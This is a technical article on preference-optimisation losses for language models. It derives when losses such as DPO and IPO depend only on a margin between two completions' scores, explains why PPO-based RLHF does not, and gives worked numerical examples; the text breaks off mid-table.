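# Which preference-optimisation losses depend only on a logit difference, and why PPO-based RLHF does not

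## Background: logits, preference pairs and two ways of training on them

Preference optimisation is a stage of language-model training that uses comparisons between answers. Someone marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a training procedure then adjusts the model towards answers like the preferred one. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers usually run with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reinforcement learning. Both aim at the same optimum but use different training signals. The DPO signal depends on the model only through how much more probable the model makes the preferred answer than the dispreferred one, while the PPO signal does not reduce to such a difference.

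### From hidden state to log-probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in a text the network computes a vector $h$, the final hidden state, from everything up to that point. The output layer holds one vector $e_k$ for each token $k$ in the vocabulary, and the inner product of the two is that token's logit:

$$z_k = \langle h, e_k \rangle$$

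A logit is a raw score. It can be negative, and the logits at a position add up to nothing in particular. (Statisticians use the same word for the log-odds of a probability, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is a different quantity.) The softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}, \qquad \log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$$

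The subtracted quantity is the log-partition term. It is the same number for every token at that position, and it depends on every logit in the vocabulary, so a token can lose probability while its own logit stays put. For two tokens $a$ and $b$ at one position the term cancels:

$$\log p_a - \log p_b = z_a - z_b = \langle h, e_a - e_b \rangle$$

In a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the log-partition term is about 2.41 and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The first token's log-probability is exactly 1 higher than the second's. If the third logit increases from 0 to 3, the log-partition term increases to about 3.41 and the probabilities become 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665, but the difference between the first two log-probabilities is still exactly 1. Any loss that uses only this difference therefore has the same value in both cases, even though the third token has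 become much more likely.

Real answers run to many tokens. The model's probability for a whole completion $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-probability is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \sum_t \Big[ \langle h_t, e_{y_t} \rangle - \log \sum_j \exp \langle h_t, e_j \rangle \Big]$$

The model $\pi$ is called the policy in the reinforcement-learning literature, and $h_t$ is the hidden state after the prompt and the first $t-1$ tokens of the answer. Suppose the two answers are "Yes, it is safe" and "Yes, but only briefly". Their hidden states are the same while their tokens agree, so the terms for those tokens cancel in the difference. The answers first differ at "it" and "but", where they still share a hidden state, so the log-partition terms cancel and leave a true logit difference. From the next token on, the contexts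 differ, so each answer has its own hidden states and log-partition terms, which do not generally cancel. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) states that the identity holds only for a single next-token comparison or at the position where two longer completions first diverge.

The phrase "logit difference" is therefore exact for one-token answers and a loose shorthand for longer ones. In general, the objectives compare a score $s(y)$ for each completion, usually its log-probability. The margin is the preferred completion's score minus the dispreferred completion's score.

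*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives the standard derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to each logit $z_v$ at its position as $1 - \pi(v)$ if $v$ is that token and $-\pi(v)$ otherwise. Training that raises one token's log-probability therefore raises its logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to that other token's current probability. Subtracting one token's derivatives from another's at the same position cancels the $\pi(v)$ terms, leaving $+1$ on one token, $-1$ on the other and zero on the rest of the vocabulary. After the answers diverge, the derivatives are for different positions in different texts, so these terms don't cancel and the gradient of the margin reaches every token in the vocabulary.

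### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred completion $y_w$ and a dispreferred completion $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). In the usual recipe, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes before departing from it, a supervised fine-tuned model generates both completions and human labelers choose between them. A supervised fine-tuned model is a pretrained model that developers have trained further on good example answers.

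Developers collect preference pairs in different ways. For InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022), labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, labelers picked the best of four responses. Developers have since handed much of the judging to other models. Lambert reports in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took preferred answers from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and dispreferred ones from a very small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, so neither answer in a pair came from the model being trained.

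To learn from pairs one needs an assumption about how they arise. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden numerical reward $r(x, y)$ and the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

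The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a given prompt leaves it unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and they show that equivalent rewards lead to the same best policy under the RLHF objective. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward scale. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, call the reward "scale-free" for this reason. That slightly overstates the point, because doubling every reward turns a 73% preference into an 88% one, so the data do determine the scale's unit.

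The model simplifies how people judge. Raheja and Pochhi note that people can favour A over B, B over C and C over A, a cycle that no single score per answer can reproduce. They also cite a result that pairwise choices alone cannot distinguish types of annotator with different tastes. Both problems affect whether a trained model behaves as its users would want, but neither changes the form of the loss function, which determines whether a gradient depends on a difference.

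### The shared objective

RLHF and DPO both start from one formal goal, which is to find a policy that earns high reward without straying far from a starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Training starts from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen network that is usually the supervised fine-tuned model. The KL divergence measures how far the current policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ drawn from the current policy, and it is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

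Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, a learned reward is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that produces very different text can get high rewards for poor answers. Second, the penalty keeps answers varied. Raheja and Pochhi note that without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer, and all less popular preferences are lost.

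Both terms are averages over answers sampled from the policy, so the value of the objective depends on the policy's whole distribution over answers, and no single pair of completions determines it.

### Two routes to it

RLHF trains a reward model and then a policy. To build the reward model, developers remove the output layer that produces logits from the supervised fine-tuned model and train the network to return one number per answer, as described in *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on a software framework for such training. They fit the reward model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs, which treats the Bradley-Terry model as a classification problem. The pairs are not used again. The policy then writes new answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the KL penalty is subtracted from the score. PPO raises the probability of answers that did better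 than expected while limiting the size of each update. RLHF uses reinforcement learning because writing an answer means choosing discrete tokens, and one cannot differentiate a reward through those choices. The training is on-policy, meaning that its data come from the current model or a very recent version of it. It also takes a lot of memory. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that estimates the expected reward.

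Direct methods train the policy on the pairs themselves. DPO, the leading example, rests on a piece of algebra that expresses the reward through the policy that would be optimal for it, so that the Bradley-Terry loss applies to the policy with no reward model in between. The quantity inside the loss is the reference-relative margin:

$$\rho = \big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big] - \big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

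and the loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta\rho)$. One can also collect the terms by answer, as *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does: each token contributes its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, and $\rho$ is the sum over the preferred answer less the sum over the dispreferred one. In its basic form the procedure is offline, which is to say that it runs on a fixed dataset and the policy generates nothing during training. Lambert points out that developers can even compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, in advance, and then drop that model from memory. This economy helped DPO and its variants into the training of Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3, among others.

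The original DPO implementation, which Lambert reproduces, stores $\rho$ in a variable named `logits`. The name fits the statistical meaning of "logit", since $\beta\rho$ is the log-odds of the predicted preference, but the variable does not hold the raw token scores that the output layer produces.

### The question and why it matters

Which objectives give a training signal that depends on the model only through the difference between two completions' scores? This question is about how the loss is computed from the scores. Under any objective, the scores depend on the weights through the whole network.

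Suppose the policy gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the dispreferred one −42, while the reference model gives −41 and −41.5. The policy's margin is 2 and the reference model's is 0.5, so $\rho$ is 1.5. If both of the policy's log-probabilities fall by 10, to −50 and −52, each answer becomes more than twenty thousand times less likely, but $\rho$ and the DPO loss stay the same. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows something similar in runs on Pythia-410M, a small open model, where the log-probabilities of preferred and dispreferred answers can both decline while the separation between them improves.

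A developer who has seen this drift under DPO will want to know whether it can also happen under another objective. That depends partly on whether the other objective also depends only on a logit difference, as does whether other DPO results carry over when their proofs use that property. Wang and colleagues write the gradient of every method they survey, including DPO and PPO, as a sum of log-probability gradients, each multiplied by a coefficient. This notation helps compare the methods, but it doesn't show whether an objective has that property, because the coefficient can come from either a margin between two fixed answers or the reward of one sampled answer.

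*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to support a more ambitious claim about what preference training does inside a model. It argues that the DPO gradient depends only on the difference $e_{y_w} - e_{y_l}$ between two output vectors, so DPO shifts the final hidden state along a few directions and leaves the model's "beliefs" as they were. The derivation assigns one output vector to each completion, as though an answer were a single token. Jafari and colleagues add that even for single tokens the direction changes with the pair, so getting one direction common to all examples requires a further approximation. *D-STEER* also offers experimental evidence. It averages the shift in hidden states between a base model and its DPO-trained version, and reports that adding this average to the base model's activations reproduced most of the trained behaviour.

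The post *Alignment may be localized* starts from a trained network instead of a loss. It reports that in at least one model, a few circuits in the middle layers account for most of the effect of preference training. That result depends on measurements, whereas part of the argument in *D-STEER* is mathematical. If that part is right for DPO, it should extend to every objective whose gradient has the same form, but PPO would need a separate argument.

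## The condition: when a loss depends only on a difference

In the literature on preference training, "logit difference" refers to three different quantities. A loss can depend on the model only through the logit difference in one sense but not in another, so the condition must specify which quantity is meant.

### Three quantities with one name

| Quantity | Formula | What the two terms have in common |
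|---|---|---|
| Token-logit difference | $z_a - z_b$ | The whole context, so one hidden state and one log-partition term |
| Log-probability margin | $\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$ | The prompt, and any opening words on which the completions agree |
| Margin in some other score | $s(y_w) - s(y_l)$, where $s$ may be the log-odds (as in ORPO) or the average log-probability per token | Depends on the score |

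The first two generally differ when completions are longer than one token, and the notation in the papers tends to make this hard to see. Jafari and colleagues write $z_y$ for the logit of a token. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses $z_w$ and $z_l$ for the log-probabilities of whole completions. Raina and colleagues write $z_{y_w} - z_{y_l}$ for two completions but evaluate it with the formula for two tokens. From here on, $z$ always means a token's logit and $s$ means a completion's score.

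### One token in one context

Take a differentiable loss $L(z_1, \dots, z_V)$ computed from the logits at a single position, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, $w$ is the preferred token and $l$ the dispreferred one. The loss is a function of $z_w - z_l$ alone exactly when, at every setting of the logits,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = 0 \ \text{ for every } k \neq w, l \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_w} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_l} = 0$$

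One direction follows from the chain rule. If $L = f(z_w - z_l)$, the derivative of $L$ is $f'$ with respect to the preferred token's logit, $-f'$ with respect to the dispreferred token's logit, and zero with respect to every other logit.

For the other direction, start from any logits and move all of them except $z_w$ and $z_l$ to zero. The loss does not change, because its derivatives in those logits are zero. Now subtract $z_l$ from both remaining logits, a little at a time. Along this path the loss changes at a rate proportional to the sum of the two derivatives, which is also zero. The logits have become $z_w - z_l$ for the preferred token and 0 for every other token, and the loss still has its original value. That value can therefore depend only on $z_w - z_l$. ∎

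Since each logit is $z_k = \langle h, e_k \rangle$, the gradient in the hidden state is the sum of the output vectors, each multiplied by its logit's derivative. Under the condition only two terms survive:

$$\nabla_h L = \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}\, e_k = f'(z_w - z_l)\,(e_w - e_l)$$

Jafari and colleagues derive this for DPO on a one-token pair, with $f' = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the reference-relative margin. The loss changes the size of the gradient with respect to the hidden state, and the pair of tokens fixes its direction.

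Ordinary supervised training fails the condition because its loss, $-\log p_w$, has a non-zero derivative in every logit. With three tokens at logits 2, 1 and 0, and the first preferred, the derivatives are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. The DPO loss for the first token over the second, with $\beta = 1$ and a reference margin of zero, has derivatives −0.269, 0.269 and 0. Each set of derivatives sums to zero, as it does for any loss that uses the logits only through the softmax, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Half of the condition is therefore redundant for such losses, since if the derivatives in all the other logits are zero, the derivatives in the two compared logits must cancel.

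A third token's logit can change during training even though the loss has zero derivative with respect to it. A gradient step that moves $h$ along $e_w - e_l$ changes the logit of token $k$ in proportion to $\langle e_k, e_w - e_l \rangle$, so the logit rises for any token whose output vector points in that direction. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and versions of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained probability.

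Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that, for one-token answers, a DPO step raises the preferred token's probability and lowers the dispreferred one's. They assume that only the output layer learns, while the hidden states stay fixed, and that the model starts with its probability spread evenly over some set of tokens. Razin and colleagues, whose result looks like the opposite, let the hidden states change too. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits have the same form in both analyses, but the results differ because training updates different weights. The condition only describes the loss as a function of the logits, so it is not enough to predict how the probabilities will change.

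### Whole completions

For longer answers, let $F(s_w, s_l)$ be the loss on one preference pair, as a function of the two completions' scores. The prompt, the lengths, $\beta$ and the reference model's log-probabilities are all fixed numbers for that pair. The loss is a function of the margin $s_w - s_l$ alone exactly when it is translation invariant:

$$F(s_w + c,\; s_l + c) = F(s_w, s_l) \quad \text{for every shift } c$$

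If $F = f(s_w - s_l)$, the shift cancels and the equation holds. For the converse, take any two pairs of scores with the same margin, such as (−40, −42) and (−55, −57). One is always the other with a constant added to both scores, here −15, so translation invariance gives them the same loss. The loss then has one value for each margin, which is what it means to be a function of the margin. ∎

This proof uses no derivatives, so it also covers losses with a corner, such as the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - m)$, where $m$ is the margin. It also holds when the scores are log-probabilities, which cannot exceed zero, because any two possible pairs of scores with the same margin differ only by a constant added to both scores.

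Where $f$ is differentiable, the gradient in the model's weights $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta F = f'(s_w - s_l)\,\big(\nabla_\theta s_w - \nabla_\theta s_l\big)$$

The factor in front is a single number that depends on the model only through the margin, but the bracket depends on the whole network, so two models with the same margin can get different updates. "The gradient depends only on a difference" is shorthand for saying that the factor depends only on the margin and that the two completions get equal and opposite weights.

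The condition also has a version in derivatives, $\partial F/\partial s_w + \partial F/\partial s_l = 0$ at every pair of scores. Chen and colleagues write the training update for any loss on a pair as

$$-\nabla_\theta F = d_w \nabla_\theta s_w - d_l \nabla_\theta s_l, \qquad d_w = -\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_w}, \quad d_l = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s_l}$$

and call $d_w$ and $d_l$ incentives. Translation invariance is the requirement that the two are always equal. Chen and colleagues tabulate the incentives for thirteen objectives and find them equal in four: DPO, IPO and two variants of DPO. All thirteen updates combine the same two gradients, $\nabla_\theta s_w$ and $\nabla_\theta s_l$, so the presence of a preferred and a dispreferred term in a gradient is no evidence that the loss meets the condition.

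Neither is the label "margin-based". Yuan and colleagues apply it to every loss they can write, up to a sign, as

$$m\big(h_w(s_w) - h_l(s_l)\big) + \Lambda(s_w)$$

where $m$, $h_w$, $h_l$ and $\Lambda$ are functions of one number (so $m$ and $h$ here are not the margin and the hidden state), and $\Lambda$ is an optional extra term in the preferred completion's log-probability. Without the extra term, the incentives are equal only if $h_w'(s_w) = h_l'(s_l)$ wherever $m'$ is not zero. One side of that equation depends only on $s_w$ and the other only on $s_l$, so for it to hold throughout, both must equal the same constant. The two inner functions are then straight lines with a common slope. With such inner functions in place, any extra term that actually varies with $s_w$ breaks the condition.

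This template is very permissive. If $m$ is the identity function, any sum of one term for the preferred completion and another for the dispreferred one fits it, even though the loss then treats the two completions independently. This allows Yuan and colleagues to list KTO, which scores good and bad answers separately, among margin-based losses, while Chen and colleagues put it in the opposite group.

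Other papers define the class more narrowly. Razin and colleagues study losses of the form $\ell_{x, y_w, y_l}(s_w - s_l)$, where the scores are log-probabilities. The subscript allows a different function for each pair, so the form includes losses with a reference model, whose margin is constant for a given pair and only shifts $\ell$ left or right. They also require $\ell$ to be convex and to slope downwards near the starting margin, so that reducing the loss widens the margin. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses one function $f(\beta\rho)$ for all pairs, with a negative slope at $\rho = 0$. Every loss in either family meets the condition, but the requirements on slope and curvature serve other purposes, since a loss that rewarded a *smaller* margin would also be translation invariant.

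Even within the family that Tang and colleagues describe, a loss need not be convex to depend on the model only through $\rho$. The Savage loss, $1/(1 + e^{\beta\rho})^2$, depends only on $\rho$, and they list it among the convex losses. But it levels off at 1 on one side and at 0 on the other, and a bounded function that isn't constant cannot be convex.

Whether a loss meets the condition also depends on the choice of score, so a claim that a loss "depends only on the difference" is incomplete unless it names the score. Suppose a loss compares average log-probabilities per token, and the preferred answer has 20 tokens and the dispreferred one 50. If both answers' total log-probabilities fall by 10, the difference between the totals stays the same, but the averages fall by 0.5 and 0.2, so the margin between them shrinks by 0.3. The loss is therefore translation invariant in the averages but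 not in the totals.

### Why the token identity does not extend to completions

DPO meets the completion condition with log-probabilities as scores, but its gradient in the hidden state is a multiple of $e_w - e_l$ only when the answers are one token long or differ in just the last token that the loss scores.

Let $n$ be the position at which the two completions first diverge. The terms before $n$ cancel and position $n$ leaves a token-logit difference, so the margin is

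$$\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} = \langle h_n,\, e_{y_{w,n}} - e_{y_{l,n}} \rangle + \sum_{t>n} \log \pi(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t>n} \log \pi(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})$$

For each token in the two sums, the derivative of the log-probability in that token's own hidden state is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\partial h_t} = e_{y_t} - \bar e_t, \qquad \bar e_t = \sum_k \pi(k \mid x, y_{<t})\, e_k$$

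The vector $\bar e_t$ comes from the log-partition term. It is the average of all the output vectors in the vocabulary, weighted by the model's current token probabilities at position $t$. At position $n$ both completions have the same average, so it cancels in the subtraction. After that, the preferred completion contributes $e_{y_{w,t}} - \bar e_t$ at each of its later positions, and the dispreferred one contributes the corresponding vectors with a minus sign. The averages at these positions belong to different contexts, so they generally don't cancel.

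A small example has numbers that one can check by hand. The vocabulary is A, B and C. The preferred completion is "A B" and the dispreferred one is "B A", so neither contains C. In the order A, B, C, the logits are:

- 2, 1, 0 at the first position;
- 0, 1, 0 at the second position, after A;
- 2, 0, 0 at the second position, after B.

The first position contributes $2 - 1 = 1$ to the margin. After A, the log-probability of B is $1 - \log(1 + e + 1) = -0.551$. After B, the log-probability of A is $2 - \log(e^2 + 1 + 1) = -0.240$. The margin is $1 - 0.551 + 0.240 \approx 0.688$, using unrounded values.

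Raising the logit of C by 3 in all three contexts leaves the first position's contribution at exactly 1, but lowers the log-probability of B after A to −2.170 and that of A after B to −1.349. The margin becomes 0.179. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference margin of zero, the DPO loss rises from 0.407 to 0.608, although the logits of A and B have not changed. If C's logit rises by 3 only in the context after A, the margin falls to −0.930, which reverses the model's preference.

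The derivatives of the original margin show where this comes from:

| Context | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Second position, after A | −0.212 | +0.424 | −0.212 |
| Second position, after B | −0.213 | +0.107 | +0.107 |

Only the first row satisfies the token condition. In the other two rows, the derivative for C is equal in size to C's probability in that context. The DPO loss multiplies every entry in the table by the same number, $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)$. *The Alignment Paradox* derives this product for each logit at each position of the preferred answer.

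The two completions in the example also consist of the same tokens. If each completion's output vector were the sum of its tokens' vectors, both would be $e_A + e_B$, and the formula $\langle h, e_{y_w} - e_{y_l} \rangle$ would give a margin of zero for every hidden state, whereas the true margin is 0.688.

*Commutator Memory* (2026), a paper on reading and steering language models, numerically checks the full accounting. It splits the rate at which the DPO loss changes, as the weights move in a chosen direction, into one share for each token in the vocabulary. A token's share is a sum over every position of both completions, and at each position it uses the token's probability in that context, minus 1 if that token occurs there. Across six pairs, the shares summed to the loss's rate of change with a median relative error of 0.0002 and a maximum of 0.004. Counting only the tokens in the two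 completions would leave out the shares of all the others.

#### When the endings are the same

The extra terms need not cancel even when the completions differ in a single word and then continue identically. Yuan and colleagues analyse this case in a simplified model whose trainable parameters are the logits themselves. After the differing word, both completions have the same token at each position, but in different contexts. The token contributes +1 to its logit's derivative on the preferred side and −1 on the dispreferred side. If the logits change in the same way in both contexts, these contributions cancel, leaving only the difference between the two probability distributions, which comes from the log-partition terms.

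They also assume that the preferred context makes the words of the common ending at least as likely as the dispreferred context does, and makes every alternative word no more likely. One DPO step then leaves the preferred answer's token log-probabilities unchanged before the differing word, raises the log-probability at that word, and lowers it or leaves it unchanged at each later position. When the later log-probabilities do fall, a longer common ending makes the total decrease larger. From the token-logit difference at the differing word alone, one would predict only the increase.

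The margin of a long completion is exactly a token-logit difference only if the two answers are identical up to their last scored token. "It is safe" and "It is risky" qualify only if the loss does not also score an end-of-text token, since that token would follow different words. When answers diverge earlier, the identity can still be a fair approximation if the model is nearly certain of every token after the divergence, because each $\bar e_t$ is then close to $e_{y_t}$ and the later terms almost vanish. Such certainty is plausible for the end of a fixed phrase, but not for two paragraphs that develop different ideas.

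#### The step in *D-STEER*

The derivation by Raina and colleagues has a gap because it treats a completion as a single token. They substitute $\log \pi(y) = \langle h(x), e_y \rangle - \log \sum_{y'} \exp \langle h(x), e_{y'} \rangle$ into the DPO loss for whole completions. This formula uses only the prompt's hidden state $h(x)$ and is right only if $y$ is the next token. The appendix of *MetaSteer* repeats the derivation and also refers to two "completions", although its setup defines $y$ as the next token.

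The algebra therefore gives a multiple of $e_{y_{w,n}} - e_{y_{l,n}}$ at only one position per pair, plus contributions from later positions that involve the entire vocabulary. Whether DPO still learns roughly one steering direction is an empirical question. Although the identity fails for long answers, the completion condition still holds, because DPO remains an exact function of the log-probability margin, whatever mixture of logits and log-partition terms makes up that margin.

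### Checking a new loss

These results give a reader three checks to run on an unfamiliar objective, after deciding which score to test it against.

To test whether a loss depends only on the margin between two completions' scores, one can take a preference pair, add the same amount to both scores, keep everything else fixed and recompute the loss. If the loss changes for any pair, it is not a function of the margin alone. Unchanged values are weaker evidence, because some losses are flat over a wide range. The hinge loss, for example, is zero for every margin above 1, so a modified version of it could pass the test there and fail elsewhere. It is therefore best to test pairs with small, large and negative margins. In code, one can also differentiate the loss with respect to the two scores and check whether the derivatives sum to zero. This has to be done one pair at a time, because violations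 can cancel in a batch average.

Many objectives add a supervised term to keep the preferred answer likely, which makes the loss depend on more than the margin. For example, the loss $-\log\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 0.1\,s_w$ is 4.127 at scores of −40 and −42 but 5.127 at −50 and −52, although the margin is 2 both times. Papers can omit such terms when they restate a method. Tang and colleagues present SLiC, an early offline method, as a hinge loss on $\rho$, and mention that they leave out the original algorithm's supervised component. Their version therefore passes the shift test, which the original fails. A KL penalty is another such term if the training code estimates it from freshly sampled answers, because its value then depends on answers outside the pair.

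In an update of the form $u \cdot (\nabla_\theta s_w - \nabla_\theta s_l)$, the weight $u$ may depend on more than the margin $s_w - s_l$. But if the update comes from differentiating a smooth loss $F(s_w, s_l)$, then $u$ can depend only on the margin. In that case, $\partial F/\partial s_w = -u$ and $\partial F/\partial s_l = u$. Because the order of differentiation does not matter, $\partial u/\partial s_w = -\partial u/\partial s_l$, so adding the same constant to both scores leaves $u$ unchanged.

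Training code can get around this by computing a weight from the model and treating it as a constant when differentiating. Suppose the code weights each pair's DPO loss by the current probability of the preferred answer. The pairs at (−40, −42) and (−50, −52) have the same margin, but the first gets about 22,000 times the weight of the second. Within each pair, the two answers' gradients still have equal and opposite coefficients, but the size of those coefficients depends on the probability of the preferred answer as well as on the margin.

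A loss can weight pairs differently and still meet the condition if the weights depend only on fixed data, such as the lengths of the answers, an annotator's confidence or the frozen reference model's log-probabilities, because training does not change these. The pairs themselves must also be fixed. If the current model generates them, each pair's loss may pass the shift test while the average loss still depends on the model's whole distribution over answers, since that distribution determines which pairs are generated.

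## DPO, IPO and other losses that meet the condition exactly

DPO is the best-known loss that passes the shift test. It passes because a sum over all possible answers cancels in its derivation, and the reference model contributes only a constant for each pair.

### Deriving DPO from the shared objective

For a prompt $x$ and a reward $r$, the objective that DPO shares with RLHF is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over answers $y$ from the policy. To find the best policy, define

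$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this expression for $r$ turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy $\pi$ appears only in the KL divergence, which is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

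Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly for a language model, because it sums over every possible answer. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Rafailov and colleagues then replace $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi$. The right-hand side becomes $\beta\rho$, the predicted preference is $\sigma(\beta\rho)$, and maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)$.

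Suppose there are three possible answers with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rewards 1, 2 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. Then $Z$ is about 3.78 and the optimal probabilities are 0.360, 0.587 and 0.053. The log-ratios $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ are −0.329, 0.671 and −1.329. Each is below its reward by $\log Z$, which is 1.329, so the differences between the log-ratios equal the differences between the rewards.

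Replacing the reward this way does not restrict which preferences the policy can represent. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This is the member with $Z(x) = 1$, so the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 fixes the reward's zero point.

Each prompt has a single $Z(x)$, so it cancels from the margin for answers of any length. The log-partition terms of the softmax, which are easy to confuse with $Z(x)$, generally stay in the margin once the two answers diverge.

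### The reference model as a fixed offset

Training never changes the reference model's margin, so inside $\rho$ it is only a constant for each pair, and DPO passes the shift test. The loss has these derivatives in the two log-probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_w} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_l} = +\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)$$

The loss's derivatives for the two answers are equal and opposite only with respect to log-probabilities. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) differentiate with respect to probabilities and find that the dispreferred answer's derivative is larger in magnitude by the factor $\pi(y_w \mid x)/\pi(y_l \mid x)$. The two results are consistent because the derivative of $\log p$ is $1/p$. Yan and colleagues use their result to explain why both answers' probabilities often fall during DPO training.

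The offset does affect how much each pair counts. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every pair starts at $\rho = 0$ with the same weight, $\beta/2$, whether or not the reference model already favours the preferred answer. Rafailov and colleagues describe the weight as larger when the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is higher for the dispreferred answer. But this reward is relative to the reference model. If the reference margin is −8 and the policy's margin is −3, then $\rho = 5$ and the implicit reward is higher for the preferred answer, although the policy is still about 20 times as likely to produce the dispreferred one.

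*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong et al., 2025) draws a stronger conclusion from this uniform start. DPO and IPO both have a non-zero slope at $\rho = 0$, so they push the policy away from the reference model even on prompts where the reference model is already ideal, unless conflicting labels cancel the push. Under fairly mild assumptions about the data, the paper proves that a loss of this kind cannot improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference model is ideal. The theorem applies to the policy that minimises the loss and doesn't quantify the damage.

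### One family, many curves

A reward model is a classifier, because the sign of the reward difference predicts which answer the judge chose. Counting its mistakes gives a step function with no useful gradient, so statisticians replace the count with a convex function of the difference. Tang and colleagues build their family, generalised preference optimisation, by taking such a function $f$ and putting $\beta\rho$ where the reward difference was:

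$$L = f(\beta\rho), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \rho} = \beta f'(\beta\rho)$$

| Loss | $f(\beta\rho)$ | Derivative in $\rho$ | Where the push to widen the margin ends |
|---|---|---|---|
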